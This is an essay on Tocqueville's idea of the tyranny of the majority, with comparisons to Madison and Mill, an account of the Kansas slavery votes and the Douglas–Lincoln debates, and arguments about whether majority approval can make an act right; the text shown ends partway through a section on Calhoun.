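# The tyranny of the majority and minorities' privacy and rights: Tocqueville's concern and its limits as a guide to technology policy

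## What Tocqueville meant by the tyranny of the majority

The tyranny of the majority is the use of a majority's power, through law or social pressure, to wrong a minority or an individual. John Adams used the phrase in 1788, but most readers know it from Alexis de Tocqueville (1805–1859), a French aristocrat and magistrate. He spent nine months in the United States in 1831 and 1832, and published *Democracy in America* in two parts, in 1835 and 1840. He admired much of what he saw there, but thought that a people without a king could wrong some of its members much as a king can, and that the American states of his day had little in place to prevent it.

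He made the argument in chapters 7 and 8 of the second part of the 1835 work. In older English editions, these are chapters XV and XVI, titled *Unlimited Power of the Majority in the United States, and Its Consequences* and *Causes Which Mitigate the Tyranny of the Majority in the United States*.

### No one to appeal to

In *Democracy in America* (2010, ed. Eduardo Nolla, trans. James T. Schleifer), Tocqueville holds that the will of the majority is the origin of all powers, yet he calls the maxim that a majority may do anything in government "impious and detestable". He reconciles these seemingly contradictory statements by separating the source of authority from its extent. A majority has the right to command, but that right is limited by justice, a law that the majority of all mankind has adopted.

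Tocqueville argues that anyone who refuses absolute power to one person has no ground for granting it to several. He treats a majority, taken as a whole, as an individual whose opinions and interests oppose those of another individual, the minority. Everyone admits, he reasons, that a single person with absolute power may abuse it, and people do not change character by gathering together or grow more patient with obstacles as they grow stronger. The argument does not require majorities to be worse than kings. In a footnote, he extends it to parties, which he compares to small nations inside a large one. If a nation can tyrannize another nation, a party can do the same to another party.

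Tocqueville thought that every society has one principle that prevails in the end, and he dismissed "mixed government", a balance of equal and opposed principles, as a chimera. He wanted to keep supreme power but put an obstacle in its way that would slow it down and give it time to moderate itself. The American states had instead weakened such obstacles. Voters chose legislators directly and for very short terms, and often bound them to a list of promises. Legislatures controlled weak governors and fixed judges' salaries every year, and in several states the majority elected the judges too. Tocqueville was writing about the states because he thought the federal government did little beyond foreign affairs.

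In the chapter's best-known passage, Tocqueville considers where a wronged person could appeal. Public opinion forms the majority. The legislature represents the majority and obeys it, and the executive serves it. The police are the majority under arms, the jury is the majority with the power to judge, and in some states the majority elects the judges. He concludes that the victim must submit to the measure, however unjust, though his manuscript had added "or flee."

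Tocqueville's claim was narrower than his rhetoric suggests. He objected that Americans had no guarantee against tyranny, not that they practised it often, and he thought their government was mild because of circumstances and habits more than laws. A long run of decent behaviour would not refute him, since his concern was whether anything would stop the majority if it did decide to wrong someone. He thought a democracy would have hardly any chance of tyranny if it had a legislature that represented the majority without being a slave to its passions, an executive with some strength of its own and an independent judiciary.

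### Tyranny with and without a law

A majority exercises legal tyranny through legislatures, officials, police, juries and courts. It exercises social tyranny through opinion, shunning and fear, with or without a law. These labels postdate Tocqueville, but the distinction is close to his. In *The Making of Tocqueville's Democracy in America*, a study of the notebooks and drafts, Schleifer (2000) points to the passage where Tocqueville credits the American majority with an immense power in fact (*puissance de fait*) and a power of opinion almost as great.

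He gave two examples of the danger, both in one footnote. In one, a Baltimore newspaper opposed the War of 1812 in a city that strongly supported it. A crowd broke the presses and attacked the newspaper's office, and the militia did not answer the call. The authorities locked the journalists in jail to save their lives, but the crowd returned at night and the militia again stayed away. The attackers broke into the prison, killed one man and left the others for dead. A jury acquitted the men who stood trial. Tocqueville got the story from a Baltimore editor named Cruse in November 1831, almost twenty years later. In the notebook entry that Schleifer quotes, the dead man is one of "the prisoners", a group that included the journalist's friends, but in the printed book he is a journalist.

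The other example came from a conversation in October 1831 with a Pennsylvanian named Smith. Tocqueville asked why he had seen no Black voters at the polls in a state founded by Quakers and famous for tolerance. Smith answered that free Black men had the legal right to vote but were afraid of being mistreated if they used it. He said that most of the white population was deeply prejudiced, and that the magistrates did not feel strong enough to enforce a law the majority disliked. Tocqueville replied that the majority, then, wanted the privilege of disobeying the law as well as making it.

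The Baltimore case is mostly an example of legal tyranny, even though no legislature acted against the paper, because the institutions that should have protected the journalists sided with the crowd. The militia would not march and the jury would not convict. Pennsylvania is a purer example of social tyranny, because the law gave the victims a right that fear kept them from using. The magistrates still contributed by doing nothing, and in practice the two kinds of tyranny often reinforce each other in this way.

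Two second-hand anecdotes are thin support for so large a thesis. A critic in The New York Review of Books quotes the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, who praised the book when it appeared but thought the scarcity of examples was perhaps its greatest defect, because it made even claims drawn from observation seem like abstract speculation.

Tocqueville wrote at more length about pressure on opinion. In America, he says, the majority draws a circle around thought, and a writer is free inside it. A writer who steps outside is not burned at the stake, but he can no longer have a political career. His critics speak openly, while those who agree with him keep quiet and move away, until he gives in and falls silent as though he were sorry for having told the truth. Tocqueville contrasts this with kings, who attacked the body to reach the soul and often failed, whereas the democratic majority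 leaves the body alone. Part of this account drew on a Baltimore doctor, who told him, in the notes that Schleifer prints, "Public opinion does with us what the Inquisition could never do." The doctor said that some young men who lost their Christian faith and announced it had to leave the country or live miserably in it, while others conformed outwardly or at least kept quiet.

In the doctor's account, a doubter lost his patients and friends only if he disclosed his doubts. Tocqueville counts the silence of such doubters purely as a loss. It was a loss for public debate, but secrecy was also the protection they had left, because people can shun only those whose beliefs they know. Tocqueville discusses freedom of thought at length in the chapter but says very little about secrecy as a defence of it.

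The chapter also contains a tension that Schleifer thinks Tocqueville never resolved. Tocqueville says that tyranny is a danger for the future and not yet common, but he also says flatly that there is no freedom of the mind in America. These claims conflict if the pressure on opinion is a form of tyranny, because that pressure already existed.

### Tyranny is not the same as arbitrary power

Tocqueville distinguished arbitrary power from tyranny, which ordinary speech often confuses. Power is arbitrary when no rule binds the person who uses it, and tyrannical when its holder uses it against the interests of the people under it. A ruler may therefore act without any legal basis but for his subjects' good, and a legislature may do a grave wrong through a properly enacted statute. In a draft, Tocqueville wrote that Louis XIV's regulation of his subjects' commercial rights on his own sovereign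 authority was arbitrary but not tyrannical.

Tocqueville adds that tyranny usually involves arbitrariness but can exist without it, so a measure may pass through every proper procedure, with a majority in favour at each stage, and still be majority tyranny. He thought American conditions encouraged arbitrary conduct as well. The majority watched its officials closely and trusted them to carry out its wishes, so it did not define their duties in advance, and officials with public opinion behind them dared to do things that astonished a European.

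### Why minorities accept defeat, and when they cannot

Most people who lose a vote obey the result. Tocqueville traces this to the majority's moral authority, which rests on the ideas that many people together are wiser than one and that the interests of the greater number should come before those of the few. Neither idea is obvious to the losers. He says the first attacks human pride in "its last refuge", and a minority gets used to it only with time.

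Self-interest also helps preserve the majority's power. In the United States, all parties were ready to recognize the rights of the majority because they all hoped to exercise those rights one day. This gave them a reason to keep the majority's powers intact. Although Tocqueville does not spell this out, a party in office that expects to lose later also has a reason to use those powers with restraint.

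The reasoning fails for a group that cannot become the majority. Tocqueville's example is an aristocracy, which could win over the majority only by giving up its exclusive privileges, and would then no longer be an aristocracy. A group that repeatedly loses on matters vital to it and cannot expect to become the majority is called a persistent minority. Its opponents have no reason to fear that it will one day hold power.

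Tocqueville then wrote that America had no such problem, because men equal to one another had populated it and it therefore contained no natural and permanent conflict of interests. This was plainly wrong about the United States in 1835, as his own notebooks show. White Bostonians had told him that prejudice kept Black children out of the schools of Massachusetts. A Baltimore lawyer had told him he feared that the next Maryland legislature would pass oppressive laws against free Black people, to make it intolerable for them to stay. Schleifer finds it striking that Tocqueville wrote so little about race in the chapters on the majority, since it would have been one of the best illustrations of the idea. He suggests that Tocqueville may have been leaving the subject to Beaumont, who was writing *Marie*, a novel about slavery and prejudice, but that more probably he was thinking mainly of white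 majorities and white minorities. Beaumont's novel supplies the missing step, which is that rich and poor restrain each other a little because the rich may become poor, but a white American who crushes Black people knows that he will never share their fate.

Many of these people were an excluded group, meaning people bound by a decision who have no vote in it, rather than a minority in the strict sense, meaning people who vote and lose. A lawyer in Ohio named Walker told Tocqueville that a Black man in his state had no political rights, could not sit on a jury and could not testify against a white person. Tocqueville's account of why minorities submit does not apply to people in that position. The Black Pennsylvanians in his footnote were an intermediate case, because they had the legal right to vote but could not use it in practice.

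The American historian Jared Sparks gave Tocqueville the theme in September 1831, when he remarked that the majority had sometimes wished to oppress the minority, but he later thought Tocqueville had taken it much too far. In letters of 1841, which Schleifer quotes, Sparks objected that a majority is not a fixed body. A man who is in it today may be out of it in a few months, so Sparks questioned what it would gain by oppression. He also complained that Tocqueville confused the majority with public opinion. The objection about changing membership is a good one for ordinary parties, but it relies on the same turnover as Tocqueville's theory of consent. Neither man's reasoning covers a group whose members everyone can identify and whom the rest will not join. The encyclopedia entry *Tyranny of the Majority* discusses such groups through the work of the legal scholar Lani Guinier, who argued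 in 1994 that winner-take-all voting is fair in principle but leaves fixed racial minorities powerless in practice. Guinier proposed a rule of taking turns, which would force majorities to consult the people they outvote.

### What held the majority back

Chapter 8 sets out three things that softened majority rule in America: the lack of a centralized administration, the influence of lawyers and courts, and the jury.

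Tocqueville had earlier distinguished two kinds of centralization. In governmental centralization, one central power makes general decisions, and this was strong in each American state. In administrative centralization, a central power carries out its own orders in detail, down to private affairs. This was almost unknown in America, and he thought liberty would soon vanish if it arrived. The majority often had the tastes of a despot, but in the words of *Causes Which Mitigate the Tyranny of the Majority in the United States*, it still lacked "the most perfect instruments of tyranny".

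Tocqueville thought the majority's despotism in the American states could be very heavy at one point without extending to everything. A legislature could pass an oppressive law, but it had no staff to apply it to each household. It relied on town and county officers whom it did not appoint and could not direct from day to day. Tocqueville compared these local bodies to hidden reefs that slow or divide a tide. The states confined themselves to a few large matters and left secondary ones alone. The majority also knew its natural strength but not how far technique could extend it.

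So the protection came mostly from what the majority could not do or had not thought of doing. No right guaranteed it, and no rule forbade a state to build a centralized administration. Tocqueville saw that the protection was therefore fragile. Thinking of France, he expected a despotism worse than any absolute monarchy in Europe if a democratic republic ever arose in a country where one man's rule had already created such an administration. In the 1840 volumes he listed the obstacles that had once kept even emperors from managing their subjects individually, beginning with "the want of information".

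Tocqueville saw lawyers as the nearest thing America had to an aristocracy. He thought legal training gave them a taste for order and forms, a respect for precedent and a quiet contempt for the judgment of the crowd, so they slowed down a public in a hurry. Judges could also refuse to apply laws they found unconstitutional, which made the courts what later writers call a counter-majoritarian institution, one that can block what a majority wants. But he thought the courts' power was limited. "The judicial power retards the people, it can not stop them," he wrote in a draft that Schleifer translates. Some states elected their judges and many let the legislature remove them, and he predicted that such arrangements would end badly.

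Tocqueville's distinction between tyranny and arbitrariness exposes a further weakness in his account of lawyers. In *Causes Which Mitigate the Tyranny of the Majority in the United States*, he writes that lawyers fear arbitrary power more than tyranny, and that they are not dissatisfied when the legislature itself undertakes to take away men's independence. Lawyers with that temperament would guard well against officials who exceed the law, but much less well against unjust statutes, which are a majority's characteristic means of tyranny.

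Tocqueville valued the jury chiefly as a school. Civil trials in particular brought ordinary citizens into daily contact with judges, taught them law, and accustomed them to judging a neighbour as they would want to be judged. The jury also spread lawyers' habits of mind to the whole people. But he wrote in the same chapter that the jury and universal suffrage are two equally powerful means of making the majority supreme. A jury could educate the majority over a generation, but it would not rescue a man whom the majority already hated, as the Baltimore verdict had shown.

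### The trouble with trusting localities

Schleifer noticed that every specific case of majority tyranny Tocqueville gave took place in a town or a city. The pressure to conform is strongest where everyone knows everyone, and the more independent a locality is, the less there is to restrain its majority. Yet Tocqueville recommended strong local government and local juries as barriers to majority tyranny. Schleifer concludes that Tocqueville never saw this dilemma in his own argument.

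Tocqueville had plenty of warning about the power of local opinion. In January 1832, a lawyer from Montgomery, Alabama, told him that local juries always acquitted a man who had killed another in a quarrel, unless the circumstances were greatly aggravating, because each juror could imagine himself on trial. The lawyer blamed the practice of drawing jurors from a single county, where people had decided the case in the tavern before they heard it in court. Tocqueville had also read, with some disbelief, that officers in New England towns could publicly denounce immoral residents, and he wrote to Sparks to ask whether this was still true. Sparks answered that they rarely did so, but still had a duty to watch over residents' morals.

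Schleifer offers some explanations for why Tocqueville did not dwell on the bigotry of small places. The New England towns had impressed him, and their citizens were unusually well educated. He wanted France's communes to have more freedom from Paris, and an essay on small-town bigotry would have given his opponents an argument. His later success with the voters of rural Normandy may have confirmed his good opinion of such places.

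Tocqueville is somewhat more hopeful in a draft included in the Nolla edition. He notes that the majority that rules a state does not always agree with the majority that rules a town, and that liberty finds a refuge where they disagree. On this reading, decentralization can keep oppression in one place from becoming uniform practice everywhere, but it does not prevent oppression within that place. This helps people who can move or whose neighbours are kinder than the legislature. It did not help Black Pennsylvanians on election day, because state law already allowed them to vote and their neighbours' hostility kept them from doing so. Schleifer adds that in the twentieth century the federal government usually took the initiative in protecting minorities, against the inertia of states and towns.

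### The milder despotism of 1840

Five years later, in the 1840 volumes, Tocqueville wrote less about the majority's legal and political power and mostly about its power over opinion, as Schleifer shows. His vocabulary also shifted from "the majority" towards "the mass", "the crowd" and "the public". He traced this power over opinion to equality. A person who is everyone's equal sees no reason to defer to any particular neighbour, but feels insignificant beside all of them together, and so trusts the general opinion more than he would trust a priest or a lord. Bad laws make this worse but do not cause it. In an unpublished draft, Tocqueville worried that people who submit long enough to the majority's judgment lose the habit of thinking, and then the wish to think.

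By this time, Tocqueville also saw a new danger that was no longer entirely the majority's doing. In *Democracy in America*, he expected democratic nations to produce an "immense and tutelary power" standing over a multitude of equal and isolated people. This power provides for their security, manages their main concerns and directs their industry. It covers society with a network of small, uniform rules, seldom forcing people to act but constantly restraining them from acting. He said that the old words despotism and tyranny did not fit this power, and that he could describe it but not name it.

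Tocqueville did not think elections cured this, because citizens leave their dependence just long enough to choose their master and then return to it, consoled by having picked their own guardians. He granted that an elected guardian was far better than an unaccountable one. But he thought it especially dangerous to take away people's freedom in small matters, because everyone feels that subjection every day, and it wears down their will without provoking resistance. As safeguards, he proposed elected local bodies, private associations strong enough to stand up to officials, a free press, and courts, which must hear a complaint however weak the person who brings it. He also defended legal formalities, though democratic peoples find them irritating, because these formalities hold back the strong and give the weak time to look around.

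The tutelary state that Tocqueville described in 1840 is a different danger from the tyranny of the majority he described in 1835, though the two are easy to confuse because both appear under the same title and he uses the word "despotism" for both. Under the tyranny of the majority, people are oppressed by others who outnumber them. The tutelary state constrains everyone, including those who voted for it, and weakens their capacity to run their own lives. One institution can do both, since an administration that can manage everyone in detail can also find and single out a few. Tocqueville's 1835 warning about the instruments of tyranny and his 1840 account of the tutelary state both describe this kind of administration.

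### Madison and Mill

Half a century before Tocqueville, James Madison, a main drafter of the United States Constitution, had treated the same danger as a problem of constitutional design. In *Federalist* No. 10, a newspaper essay of November 1787, he argued that voting can defeat a minority faction, but that a majority faction can sacrifice the public good and other citizens' rights while following constitutional forms. He proposed a large republic with many interests, where a majority is less likely to share an oppressive motive and, if it does, will find it hard to act together. Tocqueville knew the *Federalist* well and quoted No. 51 at length on the oppression of one part of society by another, but he did not accept Madison's argument about size. Schleifer traces the disagreement to how each man pictured a majority. Madison pictured a coalition that forms over an issue and dissolves,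 while Tocqueville pictured a lasting body of shared opinion, which a larger territory does not break up. Madison therefore distrusted small places and Tocqueville put his hopes in them, though Tocqueville's own examples support Madison. Madison's remedy is weaker against a prejudice that most people across the country hold, because the victims then have no rival coalition to join.

Mill took up the phrase in *On Liberty* (1859), by which time he could list it among the familiar political evils. He agreed with Tocqueville that society can oppress people without any help from officials, and thought this kind of oppression harder to escape because it reached further into the details of life. An editor's note in the edition of Tocqueville cites the scholar Joseph Hamburger's view that Mill borrowed the term and drew quite different consequences from it. Tocqueville looked for counterweights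 to the majority, such as local bodies, a legal profession and habits that slow it down, whereas Mill argued that society may use compulsion against a person only to prevent harm to others. Conduct that concerns only the person himself is outside its authority, however large the majority and however good its intentions. Tocqueville has no equivalent rule. His limit is justice, which he does not define, and he was ready to call the majority's power good when it kept licentious books from being written, so long as one remembered that the good use was an accident. Mill worried less than Tocqueville about majorities passing oppressive laws, but as the entry *Tyranny of the Majority* notes, he made an exception for antipathies of race and religion.

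## Kansas, 1854 to 1858: putting slavery to a vote

Tocqueville asked what could stop a majority that had decided to wrong someone. Nineteen years later, American politicians were arguing over whether a majority could make a wrong permissible by voting for it. The Kansas–Nebraska Act of 1854 organised two territories west of Missouri and left their settlers to decide whether to allow slavery. It repealed the ban on slavery there, which Congress had imposed in the Missouri Compromise of 1820. Stephen A. Douglas, the Democratic senator from Illinois who wrote the Act, used the term "popular sovereignty" for the principle that a territory's voters, rather than Congress, should settle the question.

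### The elections

Kansas elected a territorial legislature on 30 March 1855. Thousands of Missourians crossed the border to vote, threatened election judges and stuffed ballot boxes, according to *The Contested Election of 1855* from Civil War on the Western Border. A broadside had argued beforehand that judges could require no proof of residence beyond a man's presence in the territory on election day. Census takers had counted 2,905 legal voters in February, but the polls recorded more than 6,300 votes. Leavenworth recorded five times as many votes as it had residents.

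Alexander Stephens, a Georgia congressman who later became vice president of the Confederacy, defended the result against a House committee that had investigated it. In *On the Report of the Kansas Investigating Committee*, he argued that illegal votes void an election only if removing them would change the outcome, and he cited witnesses who swore that hundreds of settlers had arrived after the census. His legal point is sound, and it fits some districts. Cutler's *Territorial History, Part 11* lists 142 votes in the first representative district, 68 of them illegal, and a pro-slavery victory of 120 to 19. Even if every illegal vote had gone to the winner, he would still have led by 52 to 19 without them. But late arrivals cannot plausibly explain the vote in the territory as a whole, because the electorate would have had to double in about a month, and they cannot explain the vote in Leavenworth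 at all. The pro-slavery side might have won an honest count, but the fraud made it impossible to know.

Investigators could test the result by comparing the poll lists with the census, which listed voters by name. The census also defined who counted as the people of Kansas. USGenWeb, a genealogical archive, reproduces the instructions, which required a qualified voter to be free, "of white blood", at least twenty-one and resident in the territory.

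In September 1857 a convention met at Lecompton to write a state constitution. Most free-state settlers had refused to vote for its delegates. The constitution put slave property beyond the reach of any majority. *Constitution Writing*, a local-history post by Jefferson Jayhawkers, quotes the clause, which placed the right of property "before and higher than any constitutional sanction" and made title to a slave as inviolable as title to any other property.

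Many delegates had promised to submit the constitution to the voters. But after their side lost the legislature in the territorial elections that October, the convention offered voters a choice between the "constitution with slavery" and the "constitution with no slavery". Nobody could vote against the constitution itself. Douglas, in *Speech of Senator Douglas, of Illinois, on the President's Message*, told the Senate in December that he had asked many of the delegates and their friends why, and that all of them said the constitution would have lost overwhelmingly on a straight vote. Neither option freed the roughly 200 people already enslaved in Kansas, and voters could decide only whether owners might bring in more.

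Free-state voters stayed away on 21 December 1857, and the slavery clause passed by 6,266 votes to 567, according to Freehling's *The Road to Disunion* (2007). On 4 January 1858 the free-state side held a vote that allowed people to reject the whole constitution. Pro-slavery settlers stayed away, and 10,226 people voted against the constitution while 162 voted for it, with or without the slavery clause. Freehling adds the two votes together to get 6,428 for and 10,793 against. His sum counts the 567 as opponents, although their ballots had approved everything except the slavery clause. Counting them as supporters would still leave the constitution more than 3,000 votes behind.

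President James Buchanan still endorsed the Lecompton constitution, and the historian Zach Garrison traces the Democratic Party's split in 1860 to the quarrel that followed. The Senate approved the constitution, but the House refused it. Cheatham (1998) attributes the failure largely to the boycotts, which left Congress unconvinced that the constitution was legitimate. Congress then passed the English bill, which sent the constitution back to Kansas on terms that some people regarded as a bribe, according to a note in the Whitman Archive. Douglas told Illinois voters that Kansas could become a state with 35,000 people if it accepted Lecompton, but would have to wait until it had 93,420 if it refused.

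Kansas voters rejected the Lecompton constitution on 2 August 1858. KSPatriot's *Beginning of the Political Period, 1857* reports about 13,000 votes, more than 11,000 of them against. Douglas called this "nearly ten to one", but those figures put it closer to six to one. Kansas joined the Union as a free state in 1861.

An organised minority tried to impose slavery on Kansas in the majority's name, and the settlers voted it down once they had a fair vote. This is the best evidence for Douglas's principle. But he had said throughout that he would accept a vote for slavery just as readily, and Lincoln objected to that.

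### Douglas's case

Douglas seldom defended slavery as such. At Peoria, Illinois, on 16 October 1854, he argued that its horrors "had no connection with the principle in controversy", according to a newspaper report reprinted in *Abraham Lincoln's Speech at Peoria, Illinois* (1952). The principle was self-government. Douglas told the Senate that everyone agreed the people of a state or territory should settle their own courts, schools, banks and taxes, and even the law between husband and wife or guardian and ward. He saw no reason to make slavery an exception. He also found it insulting to suppose that people who moved to a new territory were less capable of managing their affairs than those who stayed at home.

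Douglas's historical argument was better. In the *Seventh and Last Debate* with Lincoln, held at Alton, Illinois, during the 1858 Senate race, he asked what would have happened if the founders had insisted on a single rule on slavery for the whole Union. Twelve of the thirteen original states held slaves, so he argued that the rule would have been slavery everywhere. Because each state had decided for itself, half of those twelve had since abolished it. The free states now had the majority in Congress, and he asked northern voters whether they would force on a minority a doctrine they would have fought when they were the minority themselves.

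Douglas also applied his rule when he disliked the results. He opposed Black suffrage anywhere and under any circumstances, but he said New York was entitled to its policy of letting Black men with $250 of property vote. He broke with a president of his own party over the Lecompton constitution, and the president retaliated by removing Douglas's allies from federal jobs in Illinois. Douglas said at Alton that he fought the constitution because it was not the act of the people of Kansas, not because of its slavery clause. In a speech printed by the Political Rhetoric Archive, he recalled with pleasure that Republicans had voted for a bill to refer Lecompton back to the settlers. If they thought that bill was fair, he had some reason to ask why they objected to his principle.

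Douglas's case for letting the people decide on slavery depended on who counted as the people. He held that white men had founded the government for white men and that the Declaration of Independence referred to nobody else, but he did not conclude that Black people ought to be slaves. He thought humanity and Christianity required giving them every privilege consistent with the safety of society, and that each state should decide for itself which privileges those were.

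### Lincoln's reply

The Kansas-Nebraska Act brought Abraham Lincoln back to politics, which he had left after one term in Congress. His *Speech on the Repeal of the Missouri Compromise*, given at Peoria, accepted that communities and individuals had an absolute right to govern themselves in matters that were exclusively their own, such as Virginia's oyster laws. But he argued that whether slavery was such a matter depended on whether the slave was a man. If the slave was not a man, what his owner did with him was the owner's business, but if he was, a white man who governed him in addition to himself was practising despotism, because "no man is good enough to govern another man, without that other's consent".

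Lincoln then argued that the South already knew the answer. In 1820 southern members of Congress had joined almost unanimously in making the African slave trade a form of piracy punishable by death, yet nobody had ever thought of hanging men for catching wild horses. Slaveholders would not let their children play with a slave dealer's children. He cited 433,643 free Black people in the country, who at $500 each would be worth more than $200 million as property, and pointed out that nobody left horses or cattle of that value wandering without an owner. Owners had freed these people or their ancestors at great cost to themselves, and he concluded that a sense of justice had moved the owners.

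Lincoln also asked why the decision should stop at the territory. If it belonged to the people of Nebraska because they had the most at stake, then it belonged to each settler individually, and no majority of neighbours could forbid a man to hold slaves. And if settlers had a sacred right to hold slaves, they must also have a right to buy them where they were cheapest, on the coast of Africa. Supporters of popular sovereignty therefore needed a reason to treat the territory as the right unit, and a vote could not provide one, because someone first had to decide who could vote. Lincoln added that the earliest settlers would decide for everyone who came later, since slavery was much easier to introduce than to remove.

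Four years later at Alton, Lincoln responded to Douglas's remark that he did not care whether slavery was "voted up or voted down". Lincoln said that anyone who saw nothing wrong in slavery could say this, but nobody who thought it wrong could say it consistently. He argued that a community that wants slaves may have them if slavery is not a wrong, but that if it is, Douglas "cannot say people have a right to do wrong".

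That line is a little too simple, because people do have a right to do some wrong things, in the sense that others may not stop them. A man may waste his inheritance or vote for the worse candidate. Douglas could have claimed a right of this kind for the settlers, and so thought slavery wrong and still left it to them. But such rights cover a person's own life and own vote. Lincoln's condition from Peoria matters here, because a right to be left alone with one's own affairs does not extend to owning somebody else. Lincoln therefore needed only the premise that a slave is a human being, which Douglas never squarely denied. Douglas did deny that Black people were the equals of white people, but that is a different claim and does not help him, since by his own account inequality did not imply slavery.

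Lincoln did not apply his principle fully. At Peoria he called for an equal voice for all the governed, then almost immediately denied wanting political equality between white and Black people. At Alton he wanted the territories kept free partly so that white men could settle there.

### What approval can establish

The case against resting morality on majority approval has four steps:

1. Majorities of voters have approved slavery.
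2. Slavery was wrong where they approved it, at the time they approved it.
3. If a majority's approval were enough to make an act right, slavery would have been right in those places.
4. So a majority's approval is not enough to make an act right.

Kansas is not evidence for the first premise, because its majority voted against slavery. The evidence comes from the older slave states, where elected legislatures maintained slavery for generations with the backing of the white electorate. Even if voters had always reached sound results, majority approval would still fail as a standard, because they can do so for reasons that have nothing to do with justice. Douglas said, for example, that Illinois had tried slavery for twelve years and dropped it because it was not profitable.

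The argument is valid, and it needs only one counterexample. It shows that majority approval does not guarantee correctness. A majority's opinion may still be evidence about what is right, and Condorcet's jury theorem gives conditions under which it is good evidence.

A relativist rejects the second premise and holds that no moral standard exists beyond what a society agrees on, so "slavery was wrong in South Carolina in 1850" either reports our own society's view or is false. The four steps do not refute this position, because they assume the premise it rejects. But relativism has implications that are hard to accept. It implies that an abolitionist in Charleston was mistaken about morality simply because he was outnumbered, and that nobody could ever improve a society's morals by persuading it that it had been wrong.

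The relativist position is also hard to apply, because someone must first decide which society's agreement counts. In the 1850s it could have been that of the settlers of Kansas, the voters of the whole Union, or the entire population of a slave state, including the enslaved, and these groups would have given different answers. The relativist might look to a society's deeper commitments instead of its latest vote. This is more plausible, but those commitments included the piracy law and the shunning of slave dealers that Lincoln described, so a southern legislature could be wrong about slavery by its own society's standards, and the vote would no longer settle the question. The men at Lecompton did not treat a vote as the standard either, since they had written that slave property stood above any constitutional sanction.

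A proceduralist accepts all four steps and says they miss the point. On this view, people vote because they disagree and need some way of deciding, not to find out what is right. A fair vote makes the result legitimate, meaning that people should obey it because of how it was made, whether or not it is morally correct. This is the most charitable reading of Douglas, and it explains why he opposed the Lecompton constitution without passing judgment on its content. Lincoln also separated legitimacy from moral correctness. He thought slavery wrong, yet he said at Alton that the South was entitled to a fugitive slave law because the Constitution guaranteed it. Respect for legitimacy can therefore do serious harm, which in this case fell entirely on the runaways. Tocqueville allowed more room to resist, and wrote that he could refuse to obey an unjust law without contesting the majority's right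 to command.

Proceduralists have to explain why a procedure binds each person it is applied to. Their usual answer is that he had a fair say and may win next time. That gives a defeated Kansas free-stater a reason to accept an honest count, but it gives a slave none, because he had no say and slavery would deprive him of any next time. So proceduralists who take fairness seriously have to condemn the territorial vote on procedural grounds, even if every ballot had been honest. They can also argue that voters may not enslave one of their number, since that would destroy the equal standing that made the vote binding. They have much weaker grounds for objecting to wrongs that leave a person able to vote and lose again.

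### Counting the enslaved

One might object that slavery is not evidence about majorities, because enslaved people had no say in it. On this view, a faction of white men who called themselves the people governed the South.

The census of 1860 found 402,406 enslaved people among South Carolina's 703,708 inhabitants, about 57 per cent, and 436,631 among Mississippi's 791,305, about 55 per cent. In those two states a minority was oppressing a majority. *The Dangers of Despotism in Tocqueville's America*, an undergraduate thesis (Flint, 2016), classes slavery as an extreme example of legislative majority tyranny. That label is wrong for both states if "majority" means most of the people living there. It fits only if one counts voters alone, because enslaved people could not vote.

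The Constitution did count slaves in apportioning seats in the House, which benefited their owners. Five slaves added as much to a state's representation as three free people. By the figures Lincoln used in 1854, South Carolina had 274,567 white people and 384,984 slaves, while Maine had 581,813 white people, yet each state had six representatives. He calculated that the rule gave the slave states twenty extra seats, seven more than the margin by which the Kansas–Nebraska Act had passed the House. The act that left slavery to the voters of Kansas therefore passed because of seats based on people who could not vote.

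If everyone had voted, including the enslaved, South Carolina and Mississippi would very probably have abolished slavery. But in the other thirteen slave states free people outnumbered slaves, and in the country as a whole there were 3,953,760 slaves in a population of 31,443,321, or about 12.6 per cent. A bloc of that size can decide a close contest when everyone else is divided, but it cannot defeat a majority united against it. In Kansas, the votes of about 200 slaves would not have changed any of the results. Outside South Carolina and Mississippi, the enslaved would have gone from being excluded to being a persistent minority that depended on the votes of free people.

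The objection improves the argument but does not refute it. The first premise becomes hypothetical, since a full electorate never approved slavery in 1860. But there were seven free people for every slave, so a full electorate could have approved it, and enslaving the eighth person would have been just as wrong. Lincoln's principle avoids this difficulty because it does not depend on numbers. It requires the consent of the person governed, and the other seven cannot consent on that person's behalf.

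### A majority of mankind

Tocqueville had already rejected the idea that a people may do as it likes in its own affairs. In *Democracy in America*, he responds to writers who claim that a people can never go beyond justice and reason in matters that concern only itself. *Unlimited Power of the Majority in the United States, and Its Consequences* translates his reply as "this is the language of a slave". He compared a nation to a jury, which applies law it does not write. In the same way, a nation applies justice on behalf of a larger society. In his view, a person who disobeys an unjust law appeals from the sovereignty of the people to the sovereignty of mankind.

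Tocqueville describes justice as the law of "a majority of mankind". If he means that the agreement of most human beings makes something just, the argument from slavery applies to him as well. Slavery existed on every inhabited continent and for most of recorded history met little organised opposition. A worldwide vote in 1700 might well have approved it, and the larger majority would not have made slaves any better off. Mankind has also never voted on anything, so no court could settle an appeal to its majority.

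Enlarging the jury does help in one practical way. A juror from outside the county is less likely to share its quarrels, and people who own no slaves and have no slaveholding neighbours have less at stake when they judge slavery. This is a reason to trust wide agreement more than local agreement, particularly where the local majority profits from its verdict. But a larger jury only makes bias less likely, because outsiders can share a prejudice too, and sometimes the whole world has shared one.

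Tocqueville's wording allows a better reading. In the translation used by Schleifer, justice is a law "made, or at least adopted" by the majority of all men. People can adopt a standard they did not create, and their agreement is then a sign that the standard is sound, rather than its source. Tocqueville goes further in a draft that Schleifer prints. He says that the majority is not all-powerful, because "humanity and reason" stand above it in the moral realm, and that when it has overstepped them it has yielded to passion, as individuals do. The argument from slavery does not refute this version, but this version no longer depends on the majority of mankind, because it holds that justice limits a people and a majority of any size can get justice wrong.

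The 1840 volumes suggest that Tocqueville would have accepted this. He wrote there that he was no more willing to put his head under a yoke "because a million men hold it for me". But he left justice undefined, so he gives readers very little help in telling a just minority claim from an unjust one. American politics had already produced a minority claim that badly needed such a test.

### Calhoun's veto

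John C. Calhoun, a South Carolina senator and former vice president, feared the tyranny of the majority as much as Tocqueville did. He was not the John Calhoun who presided over the Lecompton convention. The North was outgrowing the South, and he expected a northern majority to use the federal government against southern interests. In 1828, while vice president, he wrote an anonymous protest against a protective tariff, arguing that a state could declare a federal law void within its borders. South Carolina tried this in 1832, and Congress passed a compromise tariff the next year. His *Disquisition on Government*, published in 1851 after his death, turned the idea into a general theory. He argued that major decisions should need more than a numerical majority. They should need a concurrent majority, meaning the consent of each major interest they affect.

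The veto is a more thorough institutional design than anything in Tocqueville, because it can stop the majority, while his counterweights could only slow it down. Calhoun described white southerners as a persistent minority, since the South's share of the population was shrinking.

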